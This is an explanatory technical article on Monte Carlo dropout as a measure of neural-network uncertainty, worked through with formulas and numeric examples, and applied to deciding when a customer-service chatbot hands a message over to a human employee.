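# Monte Carlo dropout as a measure of model uncertainty, and its use in deciding when a chatbot hands over to a human

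## What dropout, model uncertainty and escalation are

Customer-service chatbots answer some messages themselves and hand others to a human employee, a handover usually called escalation. A needless escalation takes up an employee's time, while a wrong answer may lead a customer to do the wrong thing with their money. To decide automatically when to escalate, the software needs a number for each message that is high when the chatbot's answer is likely to be wrong.

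The obvious measure of a chatbot's uncertainty is the probability that its neural network assigns to its answer. Monte Carlo dropout is another way to measure it. The method runs the network several times on the same message, disables a different random part of it each time, and uses the spread of the results as the measure of uncertainty. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016), first circulated in 2015, gave the method its name and a theoretical justification.

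### Neural networks and dropout

Many customer-service chatbots contain an intent classifier, which assigns each message to one of a fixed list of requests, such as checking a balance or reporting a lost card. The classifier is usually a neural network, which turns the message into a list of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function (a common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero). Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs match the correct labels on a large set of example messages.

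The last layer produces one raw score for each request. A function called the softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

p(request k) = exp(score k) / Σⱼ exp(score j)

For three requests with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These values are positive and add up to one whatever the message was.

Dropout was introduced to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits chance patterns in its training examples as well as real ones and then does badly on new inputs. Large networks are capable of this. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) switched off each hidden unit with probability 0.5 every time they showed the network a training example. Each unit therefore had to learn something useful that didn't depend on particular other units being present. On MNIST, a standard test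 of 10,000 handwritten digits, the best published result for a plain network was 160 errors. Dropout in the hidden layers, combined with a limit on the size of the weights, reduced this to about 130. Dropping a random 20% of the pixels as well reduced it to about 110.

In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) described the procedure as training a huge number of networks at once. A network with n units contains 2ⁿ "thinned" networks, one for each pattern of units left on, and all share the same weights. Each training step picks one at random and improves it slightly.

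Engineers normally switch dropout off when the network is in use. Leaving it on would make the output random, so the same message could get different answers, and running all 2ⁿ thinned networks to average their predictions is infeasible. Srivastava and colleagues instead kept every unit on and multiplied its outgoing weights by p, the probability of keeping a unit during training. Suppose a unit has an output of 2, an outgoing weight of 3 and p = 0.5. During training it contributes 6 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 3. In use, the weight becomes 1.5, so the unit contributes 3 every time. Hinton and colleagues noted that, for a network with one hidden layer and a softmax output, this method gives exactly the geometric mean of all the thinned networks' predictions. In deeper networks it is an approximation that works well in practice.

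The shortcut keeps only the average, so it loses information such as how much the thinned networks differ from one another on a given input. Monte Carlo dropout is meant to recover that information.

### Why a softmax probability of 0.99 can mislead

A softmax output of 0.99 may not mean a 99% chance of being right, and Rudner and Toner (2024) give two reasons in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. Training rewards correct answers far more directly than accurate probabilities, so an answer scored at 99.9% is not necessarily more likely to be right than one scored at 95%. The softmax also cannot express "none of the above", so a zip-code reader shown a squashed bug must still divide a total probability of one among the ten digits.

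Developers can add a "none of the above" class, but they rarely have examples that represent everything a user might send. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, tested this approach on 150 kinds of request people make to a digital assistant, plus out-of-scope questions that fit none of them. When they trained BERT, a pretrained language network, with an extra class built from 100 out-of-scope examples, it caught only 40% of the out-of-scope test questions. With 250 examples it caught 59%. They also tried rejecting any message whose top probability fell below a cut-off. With this method, BERT labelled 96% of the ordinary requests correctly but caught only 52% of the out-of-scope questions. A chatbot using it would have answered the other 48% as if the customer had asked something else.

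Gal and Ghahramani illustrated the cause with a sketch of an idealised problem with two classes. The training data occupy a short stretch of a horizontal axis, where the fitted function, whose output feeds the softmax, follows them. Beyond that stretch, no data constrain the function, and it continues in the same direction. At a point x* far from the data, the function is so high that the softmax gives class 1 a probability of 1. Yet many other functions fit the training data about as well and diverge outside it, and some of them would be very low at x*. Passing all these functions through the softmax, instead of only one, gives a wide range of probabilities at x*, which better reflects what the data support.

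*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a general version of this sketch. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every class score is a straight-line function of the input. As almost any input is scaled up, it moves outward in a fixed direction and eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, each score changes at a constant rate, the rates differ between classes, and the gap between the highest score and the rest grows without limit. The top softmax probability therefore tends to 1. The scores 2, 1 and 0 gave a top probability of 0.67, and five times those scores, 10, 5 and 0, give 0.99. No cut-off on the softmax output can catch such inputs.

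The theorem applies only when inputs can grow without bound. Hein and colleagues point out that it therefore does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values lie in a fixed range, and the same caution seems right for text. But confident errors on ordinary inputs are easy to find. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two photographs that a strong image classifier got wrong, labelling one "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty and the other "stone wall" with 88%. The softmax probability is still somewhat useful, as the 52% in the chatbot test indicates, but it is a weak signal for messages unlike the training data, which are the ones a chatbot most needs to hand over to a human.

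### Averaging over the posterior

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) attributes the overconfidence mainly to ordinary training, which produces a single set of weights and doesn't account for the alternatives. Hinton and colleagues observed that when a network is large and labelled data are scarce, many different sets of weights fit the training data almost perfectly but make different predictions on new data.

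Bayesian statistics supplies a way to keep all of them in play. Gal (2016), in *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that expands on the original paper, sets out the steps. One begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights w that expresses which settings seem reasonable before any data arrive; a bell curve centred on zero for each weight is a common choice. The training data then raise the probability of settings that explain them well and lower the probability of the others. The result is the posterior, p(w | data), given by Bayes' theorem:

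p(w | data) = p(data | w) p(w) / p(data)

To predict the label y of a new input x, one asks every possible setting of the weights for its prediction and averages the answers, weighting each by its posterior probability:

p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | data) dw

This average is the predictive distribution. Suppose that only two settings of a bank chatbot's weights remain plausible after training, with posterior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. When a customer sends an unusual message, the first setting gives a probability of 0.99 that the customer wants to cancel a card, and the second gives 0.10. The average is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.10, or about 0.63. Ordinary training would most likely have found the first setting, and the chatbot would have given a probability of 0.99. The average is lower because it includes the second setting, which is nearly as plausible given the same training data.

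Srivastava and colleagues called this kind of averaging the "Bayesian gold standard" and said that, with unlimited computation, it would be the best way to control overfitting in a network of fixed size. Nobody can carry it out for a real network, because the denominator in Bayes' theorem, p(data), is an integral over every possible combination of weights. In simple models such as linear regression, the prior and the data fit together in a way that lets one solve the integral by hand. In a neural network, the weights sit inside layers of non-linear functions, and no such solution exists. Trying every combination is also infeasible. One of the digit-reading networks that Srivastava and colleagues trained had more than 65 million weights, so trying just ten values for each would mean 10 to the power of 65 million combinations, with a pass through the training set for every one.

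Researchers therefore approximate the posterior. According to Rudner and Toner, exact Bayesian inference would guarantee an accurate account of the model's uncertainty, but any approximation loses that guarantee. Gal and Ghahramani claim that a network trained with dropout already contains a usable approximation, which they derive using Gaussian processes (probability distributions over functions). How much trust the resulting uncertainty estimate deserves depends on how good that approximation is.

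### Two kinds of uncertainty

A customer writes to the bank's chatbot, "I need to change my card." This could mean replacing a damaged card or changing which card pays a monthly bill. Customers use the same words for both requests, so a thousand more training examples would leave the odds at about even. Uncertainty that comes from noise or ambiguity in the data is called aleatoric.

The second message reads "My father died last week and I have his card, what do I do?" Nothing in the training data concerned a death. Based on the word "card", one plausible setting of the weights might give a probability of 0.99 to reporting a lost card, while another might give 0.99 to ordering a replacement. This uncertainty is called epistemic uncertainty, or model uncertainty. It reflects what the model has not learned, and training on labelled messages from bereaved customers would reduce it.

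Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the same contrast with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Someone asked to call the toss and someone asked whether "kichwa" means head or tail may both put the odds at fifty-fifty, but only the second person can settle the matter by looking it up. The averaged prediction hides this difference, since for both messages to the bank it can be near 0.5 for each of two requests. For the ambiguous message, all the plausible settings of the weights give about 0.5, while for the unfamiliar one they give confident, contradictory answers.

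Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that the source of uncertainty starts to matter when a system may decline to decide or can get more information. A chatbot can do both. One clarifying question would probably resolve the message about changing a card, whereas the bereaved customer should reach a person.

*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) helped make these terms standard. It describes epistemic uncertainty as the part that enough data would remove, and claims that it can identify inputs unlike the training data, while aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot. Later work has challenged both claims.

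*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some epistemic uncertainty remains after any amount of further data of the kind the system meets in use, but disappears after a single observation obtained another way. For a chatbot, an example might be a new product that no customer has written about yet. One note from the product team might teach the classifier enough about it, whereas more old transcripts would teach it nothing. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) also point out in *Position* that uncertainty about an ambiguous message, the textbook aleatoric case, becomes reducible once the chatbot can ask what the customer meant.

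The claim about unfamiliar inputs matters more for escalation, and the measurements are discouraging. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a benchmark in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, across a wide range of methods, had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so the two estimates put inputs in nearly the same order. The aleatoric estimate also picked out unfamiliar inputs about as well as the epistemic one. In *Position*, Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) trained five networks on photographs of animals and vehicles, then mixed in pictures of house numbers. The house numbers tended to have high total uncertainty, but so did many ordinary photographs, and the epistemic part was not systematically higher for the house numbers. Measuring disagreement among models also can't detect an error when every plausible setting of the weights gives the same confident wrong answer. Aldomà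 and colleagues conclude that a system needs a separate estimate of whether an input belongs to the domain.

Part of the trouble is that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are loosely defined. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds that researchers, including Gal and Kendall, have used each word for several different mathematical quantities. It proposes starting from the decision to be made and the consequences of getting it wrong, which suits a chatbot operator well. The two words are still useful for thinking about why a message is hard, but it would be unwise to assume that a program can reliably separate the two kinds of uncertainty and route messages accordingly.

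### Referral to a human in the original paper

When Gal and Ghahramani proposed Monte Carlo dropout, they wrote in their introduction that if a classifier returns a result with high uncertainty, "we might decide to pass the input to a human for classification." Their examples were a post office sorting letters by zip code and a nuclear power plant where software manages critical infrastructure. Gal's thesis adds another option, in which a small, fast model handles most inputs and passes the uncertain ones to a slower, more elaborate model.

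The paper did not mention chatbots, and the post office is an easier setting in some respects. An unreadable envelope can wait in a tray until a clerk has a few seconds to read five digits. A chat customer is waiting for a reply, and the employee who takes over has to read the conversation and work out the problem. Where the operator sets the threshold for escalation therefore matters more for a chatbot, but Gal and Ghahramani did not say where to set it.

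## How repeated dropout passes give an uncertainty estimate

Monte Carlo dropout works with any network that has dropout in it, and it leaves the training unchanged. The procedure for one message is:

1. Leave dropout on, although the training is over.
2. Draw a mask, which is a random 0 or 1 for each unit in the layers with dropout. A 0 switches the unit off for this pass, and it comes up with a probability equal to the dropout rate.
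3. Run the message through the remaining units and record the output. This is one forward pass.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh masks until there are T outputs.
5. Take the average of the T outputs as the prediction.
6. Take their spread as the uncertainty.

In a classifier, the outputs to average are the probabilities that come out of the softmax, not the raw scores that go into it.

Standard dropout makes a single pass instead, with every unit on and the weights scaled down. The two methods can give different predictions, because averaging before a non-linear function isn't the same as averaging after it. The unit from the earlier example contributes 6 or 0 during training and 3 after rescaling. If the next unit subtracts 4 from what it receives and then applies a ReLU, it outputs 2 in half the random passes and 0 in the rest, for an average of 1. In the rescaled pass it outputs 0, since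 3 minus 4 is negative.

Srivastava and colleagues had already tried averaging random passes and found that the rescaled pass gave nearly the same result. Gal and Ghahramani acknowledge that the averaging was not new. They added step 6 and an argument for treating the spread as Bayesian uncertainty.

### When the output is a number

A bank might train a network to predict how many minutes an employee will need to resolve a conversation. If fₜ(x) is the output of pass t for conversation x, the formulas for the predicted value and its variance are:

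mean = (1/T) Σₜ fₜ(x)

variance = 1/τ + (1/T) Σₜ fₜ(x)² − mean²

Together, the last two terms of the variance are the sample variance of the passes, which is the epistemic part. The term 1/τ is the aleatoric part, the variance of the noise that would remain even if the weights were right. The constant τ, called the model precision, comes from the Bayesian derivation. If four passes give 4, 5, 6 and 9 minutes, the mean is 6 and the sample variance is 3.5. Adding a noise variance of 1 gives a total of 4.5, or a standard deviation of about 2.1 minutes.

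Because τ is a constant, it adds the same amount to the uncertainty estimate for every conversation, even though the time needed is less predictable for, say, fraud complaints than for password resets. Gal addresses this by giving the network a second output that estimates the noise for each input.

Gal and Ghahramani tested the method on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa, Hawaii, and had the networks extrapolate beyond them. At a point far from the data, standard dropout gave a plainly wrong value with no indication of uncertainty. The mean from Monte Carlo dropout was also wrong there, but the results of the individual passes varied widely, which marked the prediction as unreliable.

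### When the output is a category

An intent classifier outputs a list of probabilities, and there are several ways to reduce T such lists to one number. Write pₜ(k) for the probability that pass t gives to request k, and p̄(k) for the average over all passes. The simplest score is the predictive entropy:

H = −Σₖ p̄(k) ln p̄(k)

The entropy of the average prediction across passes is zero when the average puts all the probability on one request, and highest when it spreads the probability evenly across all of them. This entropy measures total uncertainty, because the average can be even either when each pass spreads its probability evenly or when different passes put most of their probability on different requests.

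Mutual information separates those ways. One calculates the entropy Hₜ of each pass by itself, using pₜ(k) in place of p̄(k), and subtracts the average of these from the predictive entropy:

I = H − (1/T) Σₜ Hₜ

The subtracted average is high when individual passes are undecided, and researchers usually interpret it as aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder is high when the passes disagree with one another, and researchers usually interpret it as epistemic uncertainty.

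To calculate Gal's version of the variation ratio, one draws a label at random from the probabilities of each of the T passes, counts how often the most common label came up, and computes 1 − count/T. Like predictive entropy, this score tracks total uncertainty. Taking the most probable label from each pass, instead of drawing one at random, changes what the score measures. If every pass gives 0.55 to one request and 0.45 to another, the score with random draws tends towards 0.45, while the score with the most probable labels is exactly 0 because every pass yields the same label.

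The last score is the standard deviation of the top request's probability across passes, where the top request is the one with the highest average probability. Like mutual information, it tracks disagreement between passes, but it is easier to explain to a colleague. Gal describes a group that made early use of a similar score when labelling objects in aerial images of cities. They made 10 passes and averaged the standard deviations of all the classes. The score was higher at the edges of objects and where the network's labels were wrong.

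### Two uncertain messages

Consider two messages, each of which could be making either of two requests, to see the difference between these scores. The example is adapted from one that Gal gives with pictures of cats and dogs. For message A, every pass gives the probabilities (0.5, 0.5). For message B, half the passes give (0.98, 0.02) and the other half give (0.02, 0.98).

The passes average to (0.5, 0.5) for both messages, so both have a predictive entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). Each pass for message A also has an entropy of 0.693, so its mutual information is 0.693 − 0.693 = 0. Each pass for message B has an entropy of only 0.098, because a probability of 0.98 is close to certainty, so its mutual information is 0.693 − 0.098, or about 0.595.

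| Score | Message A | Message B | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 | Total uncertainty |
| Average entropy of single passes | 0.693 | 0.098 | Indecision within each pass |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.595 | Disagreement between passes |
| Variation ratio, for large T | 0.5 | 0.5 | Total uncertainty |
| Standard deviation of one request's probability | 0 | 0.48 | Disagreement between passes |

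Message A corresponds to the ambiguous request to change a card, and message B to the message from the bereaved customer. A chatbot can't tell the two apart by predictive entropy, but with mutual information as the score, it can ask a clarifying question for A and escalate B to a human.

This matters only if the chatbot can ask questions. If it can only answer or escalate, an answer to either message has the same estimated 50% chance of being wrong, so the operator needs only predictive entropy.

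### The rotated digit

Gal and Ghahramani demonstrated the method for classification by rotating a handwritten 1 in steps to produce 12 images. They trained LeNet, a small image-recognition network, on the MNIST digits, with dropout only before the last layer, at a rate of 0.5. They made 100 passes for each image and plotted every result for the highest-scoring digits.

The predicted digit was 1 for the first five images, 5 for the next two and 7 for the last five. For the first image, the raw scores for 1 clustered well away from the scores for other digits, so the choice of mask made no difference. For an image in the middle of the sequence, the clusters overlapped. The network still labelled it a 5, but the softmax probability for 5 ranged over almost the whole interval from 0 to 1, depending on the mask. Gal and Ghahramani wrote that it would be unreasonable to return a 5 here and that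 one would expect the model to ask a person for a label.

The demonstration shows clearly what the spread looks like, but it is weak evidence that the spread is useful. It uses a single digit, and the reader has to judge the overlap by eye. The paper suggests entropy or the variation ratio as a score, but it does not report either for the 12 images or test how many wrong labels a cut-off would have caught.

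### Choosing the number of passes

Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw their carbon dioxide plots and showed that 10 gave a reasonable estimate of the mean and the spread. In his thesis, Gal measured how an image classifier's error rate on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, fell as the number of passes grew. Twenty passes were enough for a clear improvement, and by 100 the error had levelled off at 7.71%, compared with 7.95% for standard dropout.

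Those error rates are for the average, and estimating the spread can take more passes. For a message like B, ten passes are enough, because the chance that they all agree is 0.2%, compared with 25% for three passes. But if only one mask in ten changes the answer, ten passes will miss the disagreement 35% of the time, and twenty will miss it 12% of the time. A small T also makes predictive entropy and mutual information too low on average. Because the masks are random, the chatbot may escalate a message whose score is close to the operator's threshold one time and answer it the next.

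The passes do not depend on one another, so an engineer can copy the message T times and process the copies as one batch. The time saved depends on the hardware.

### Choosing the dropout rate

The dropout rate matters because the masks are the only source of spread between passes. At a rate of zero, every pass is identical and all disagreement scores are zero. The two works use very different rates: 0.5 for the digits, 0.1 or 0.2 for carbon dioxide, and 0.05 or 0.005 for small networks with 50 units.

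Gal advises that larger networks need higher dropout rates and that, at a given network size, lowering the rate reduces the uncertainty. Training also adapts the weights to the rate, which complicates this relationship. When Gal and Ghahramani compared rates of 0.1 and 0.2 on the carbon dioxide data, using networks with a different non-linear function (tanh), the lower rate gave less uncertainty early in training, but by the end the two were almost indistinguishable.

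Practitioners usually choose the dropout rate by training networks at several rates and keeping the one that gives the highest probability to the correct answers on held-out data. Choosing by accuracy alone would ignore the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Gal also describes a way to learn the rate during training, by replacing the on/off masks with values between 0 and 1 that are nearly always close to 0 or 1. He tested it on points scattered around a straight line. The first layer's rate stayed close to zero at every dataset size, while the rates in the other layers fell from about 0.5 with 10 points to between 0.1 and 0.2 with 10,000. A rate that suits a new chatbot with few labelled messages may therefore be too high a year later, when there are more.

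### Choosing the layers

Engineers who build image classifiers often put dropout only near the end of the network, as in the digit experiment. The earlier layers then produce the same numbers on every pass, so the spread reflects uncertainty about the last layers but not about how the earlier ones process the input. The same applies to an intent classifier whose developers add a final layer with dropout to a pretrained language network and leave the rest fixed.

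Gal tested repeated random passes on a version of LeNet with dropout after every layer. With standard dropout, which rescales instead of sampling, the network did badly on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. With the same weights and 50 random passes, it had the lowest error of all the versions he compared. Rescaling evidently gets worse as dropout is added to more layers of an image network, which may explain why engineers had avoided using dropout there. Gal notes, however, that a later group found little difference between the two methods.

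He found no gain on ImageNet, whose photographs fall into a very large number of classes. His tentative explanation is that the average probability of the right class was only slightly above the others, so the probability ranges across passes overlapped for nearly every image. This is a reason for caution with chatbots that choose among hundreds of requests, though text may not behave like ImageNet.

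For recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, Gal draws a single mask per pass and keeps it for the whole sentence. A new mask at every word would change the weights partway through, and the pass would no longer correspond to one setting of the weights. In a test of predicting the next word, his larger network had a perplexity (a measure of error, where lower is better) of 75.2 with the standard shortcut and 73.4 with 1,000 random passes.

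Changing any of these settings changes the scale of the scores, so the same score can mean different things in different networks. In Gal's example, a standard deviation of 5 indicates high uncertainty if nearly all held-out inputs score between 0.2 and 2, but low uncertainty if most score between 10 and 15. He recommends ranking each score against the held-out scores.

### The dispute over splitting the uncertainty

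Many researchers split predictive entropy into mutual information and average entropy. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls the split standard for choosing which examples to label, deciding when a model should decline to answer, and detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of image classifiers, calculates it from T dropout passes with the formula above and calls the result a clear indicator of epistemic uncertainty.

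Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that mutual information is not an appropriate measure of epistemic uncertainty. Their main example amounts to a third message, C, for which the passes give the first request every probability between 0 and 1 equally often. This is a common way to represent complete ignorance, so you would expect epistemic uncertainty to be at its highest. But the mutual information is only 0.193, about a third of the value for message B. It is highest for a more extreme version of B, in which half the passes give a probability of exactly 1 and the others exactly 0, even though that pattern narrows the matter down to two definite possibilities. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance.

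A chatbot that escalated when mutual information exceeded 0.3 would hand message B to a person but treat message C as merely ambiguous, although the network's output is even less informative for C than for B.

They also object that mutual information depends on where in the probability range the passes disagree. It is 0.020 when the passes are split evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, but 0.062 when they are split evenly between 0.79 and 0.99, although the gap is the same. This objection seems weaker for a chatbot, because moving from 0.79 to 0.99 cuts the estimated chance of error from 21% to 1%, which matters much more to an operator than a move from 0.4 to 0.6.

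Another problem is that the aleatoric half of the split comes from the network's own predictions, which are unreliable when it has learned little. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available data. In three of the four cases, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty fell as the amount of data grew, although the data were no less ambiguous. When they shrank the digit images to about three pixels by three, accuracy collapsed while mutual information mostly stayed low. This second result is less damaging, because no amount of training could restore the information lost in shrinking an image. The experiments used groups of ten separately trained networks and a method that fits a bell curve around the trained weights, rather than dropout, but the formulas were the same.

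Some researchers responded with new formulas. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proposes working with one request at a time and splitting the variance instead of the entropy:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pₜ(1 − pₜ) + variance of pₜ

This gives 0.25 = 0.02 + 0.23 for message B and 0.25 = 0.25 + 0 for message A. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts this version on the grounds that it avoids the faults of mutual information. This version does remove the dependence on location, but the variance for message C is 0.08, still well below the 0.23 for message B. Conflict therefore still scores higher than ignorance, if ignorance means an even spread.

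*Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) replaces mutual information with the average KL divergence, a measure of mismatch, between two randomly chosen passes. The result is 1.87 for message B and 0.5 for message C, which ranks them in the same order as before.

Others still use mutual information. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges its drawbacks but uses it because it is widespread, has a strong conceptual basis and has worked in practice. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) reply more thoroughly in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, showing that both splits follow from a single formula once one has chosen how to penalise wrong predictions. A penalty based on the logarithm of the probability produces entropy and mutual information, while a squared error produces the two variances. On this view, there is no uniquely correct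 measure, and an operator should start from the kind of error that matters.

Some researchers call mutual information "disagreement" rather than "epistemic uncertainty", because its formula does not refer to learning or further data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* supports this choice by proving that two common claims about epistemic uncertainty cannot both be true: that it equals the mutual information, and that it is the part of uncertainty that more training data would remove.

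"Disagreement" is also the better word for dropout, because it describes what the passes measure. The formula that Alamri and colleagues derive also has a third term, grounding, which is the gap between the averaged prediction and the true probabilities. An operator cannot estimate this gap by running more passes, because every pass comes from the same trained network. The operator has to check the scores against messages with known correct answers.

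## Why Gal and Ghahramani linked dropout to deep Gaussian processes

The spread of a network's answers across dropout passes shows how much the answer depends on the mask. Treating that spread as uncertainty requires a reason to think that the masks represent the different weights that are plausible given the training data. Gal and Ghahramani found one in Gaussian processes, an older statistical method that can sometimes calculate its uncertainty exactly. They argued that ordinary dropout training already performs approximate inference in a layered version of that method, called a deep Gaussian process.

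### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. If one draws a function from it and looks at the function's values at any list of inputs, those values have a joint Gaussian distribution, which is a bell curve in several dimensions. Two choices specify the process: an average value, usually zero, and a covariance function k(x, x′), which gives the degree to which the values at x and x′ vary together. A common choice is the squared exponential:

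k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2)

Suppose a noiseless measurement of the function at x = 0 gives 2. At x = 0.5, the covariance with the measured point is 0.88, and Bayes' theorem gives a mean of about 1.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.47. At x = 3, the covariance is only 0.01, so the mean is close to zero and the standard deviation is almost 1, nearly the same as before the measurement. The uncertainty grows with distance from the data, which the softmax probability did not show.

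The exact calculation requires inverting an N × N matrix, where N is the number of training examples, and Gal and Ghahramani note that the time this takes grows with N³. Ten times as many examples therefore take about a thousand times as long. An exact formula also exists only when the output is a number, so an intent classifier would need an approximation anyway.

Neural networks handle large datasets easily, and statisticians already knew they were connected to Gaussian processes. In the mid-1990s, Radford Neal showed that a network with one hidden layer and random weights approaches a Gaussian process as the layer gets wider, because its output is a sum of many independent contributions and such sums tend towards a bell curve. But his result concerns infinitely wide networks, and Gal and Ghahramani point out that the properties of Gaussian processes don't easily carry over to finite ones.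 They wanted a link that held for the networks engineers were already training.

### Stacking the processes

Neal's result concerns a single hidden layer, while most networks have several. Damianou and Lawrence (2012), in *Deep Gaussian Processes*, stacked Gaussian processes in the same way, with the output of each serving as the input of the next:

y = f_L(… f₂(f₁(x)) …) + noise

Each of the L functions is a draw from its own Gaussian process. Stacking helps because a single Gaussian process can represent only a restricted class of functions, as *Variational Auto-encoded Deep Gaussian Processes* (2015) explains. *Nested Variational Compression in Deep Gaussian Processes* (2014) cites a result that, with certain covariance functions, stacked processes produce very steep changes more often than a single process.

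The drawback is that the posterior no longer has an exact formula, even when the output is a number, because nobody observes the values passed between layers. Damianou and Lawrence used an approximation and fitted models to only 150 images of digits. Five layers, the most they tried, scored best on their criterion for comparing models. In their method, the number of quantities to learn grows in proportion to the number of training examples, according to *Deep Gaussian Processes* (2021), a survey with the same title as their paper. Gal and Ghahramani approximated the stacked model in a different way, which led them to dropout.

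### From a covariance function to a network

The argument begins with a covariance function made of hidden units:

k(x, x′) = ∫ p(w) p(b) a(w·x + b) a(w·x′ + b) dw db

In the formula, w is the list of one unit's input weights, b is its bias (a constant added to the weighted sum), and a is a non-linear function such as the ReLU. To evaluate the formula, one would draw the unit's weights and bias at random, run both inputs through the unit, multiply the two outputs, and average the product over all possible draws. Two inputs have a high covariance if the same random units respond strongly to both.

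Since nobody can average over infinitely many units, Gal and Ghahramani draw K of them and average over those:

k̂(x, x′) = (1/K) Σⱼ a(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) a(wⱼ·x′ + bⱼ)

Suppose K = 4 and the units output (2, 0, 1, 0) for one message, (1, 0, 3, 0) for a second, and (0, 2, 0, 1) for a third. The covariance of the first two messages is (2 + 0 + 3 + 0)/4 = 1.25. The covariance of the first and third is zero, because no unit has a nonzero output for both.

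A Gaussian process with this sampled covariance function is the same thing as a network with K hidden units:

f(x) = √(1/K) Σⱼ vⱼ a(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

The output weights vⱼ are drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of f(x) and f(x′) over these draws is exactly k̂(x, x′). The input weights wⱼ are also drawn from a Gaussian, so the model is a network with a Gaussian prior on every weight. K is the number of units in the layer and can be finite. The sampled covariance k̂ only approximates the original one, and the approximation is rougher for narrow layers.

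For a network with more layers, Gal and Ghahramani feed the output of one Gaussian process into the covariance function of the next. The output weights of the first layer already serve as the input weights of the second, and another random weight matrix between them would give the product of the two a complicated prior. They therefore change the covariance function slightly for later layers, so that it averages only over random biases, and they estimate that average with a single draw. They chose these pieces to match a standard network. That is legitimate, but it means that the "deep Gaussian process" in their claim is a particular one, designed to resemble the network.

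### Zeroed units as a stand-in for the posterior

The next task is to find the posterior over the weights, given the training data. As in any Bayesian neural network, it is intractable. Gal and Ghahramani use variational inference, which replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. Closeness here means a small KL divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = ∫ q(ω) log[q(ω)/p(ω)] dω

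The symbol ω stands for all the weights together. The divergence is zero if q and p are identical and positive otherwise.

Statisticians are free to choose the family, and Gal and Ghahramani choose one that reproduces dropout. For each layer i, they write the random weight matrix as

Wᵢ = Mᵢ · diag(zᵢ)

where Mᵢ is an ordinary matrix of fixed numbers, and zᵢ is the mask for the units feeding into the layer, with p again the probability of keeping a unit. Multiplying by diag(zᵢ) sets all the outgoing weights of a unit to zero whenever its entry is 0. Training adjusts only the numbers in Mᵢ.

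If a unit has outgoing weights of 3 and −1 and a keep probability of 0.9, the approximating distribution gives a probability of 0.9 to the pair (3, −1) and 0.1 to the pair (0, 0). Every other pair, even one as close as (2.9, −1.1), has zero probability. Drawing from this distribution is the same as running the network with dropout on, which is why the method is so easy to use.

The argument depends mostly on this choice, which is hard to defend as a description of anyone's beliefs about the weights. A more natural posterior would cover a continuous range and narrow as the network saw more data. Under dropout, the standard deviation of the weight of 3 is 3 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.9, however many messages the network has seen, unless training changes the weight or an engineer changes the dropout rate.

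Gal's partial answer is that a fixed spread in the weights does not imply a fixed spread in the predictions, because later layers can stretch or squeeze it. In his illustration, only the first layer is random, and the later layers are flexible enough to turn its randomness into any distribution. He adds that this would be undesirable in a real network, since the later layers would have no uncertainty of their own. Unlike earlier approximations that treated every weight as independent, the family also preserves some of the correlation between weights by making a unit's outgoing weights vary together.

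### One random mask per example

Nobody can calculate the divergence from the posterior directly, because the posterior is the thing that is missing. A standard rearrangement gets round this:

KL(q ‖ posterior) = log p(data) − ∫ q(ω) log p(data | ω) dω + KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on q, so we only need to minimise the sum of the other two. One is smaller when q favours weights that explain the training data, and the other is larger when q is further from the prior. Since a KL divergence can't be negative, the negative of this sum can never exceed log p(data). Statisticians call this lower bound on log p(data) the evidence lower bound, and often use it to compare models.

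The term for the training data is an average over all possible masks, which is infeasible to calculate. Gal and Ghahramani estimate it with one random mask per training example, drawn anew each time the example is used, as in standard dropout training. The estimate is noisy but correct on average, so the usual theory of training with noisy estimates applies.

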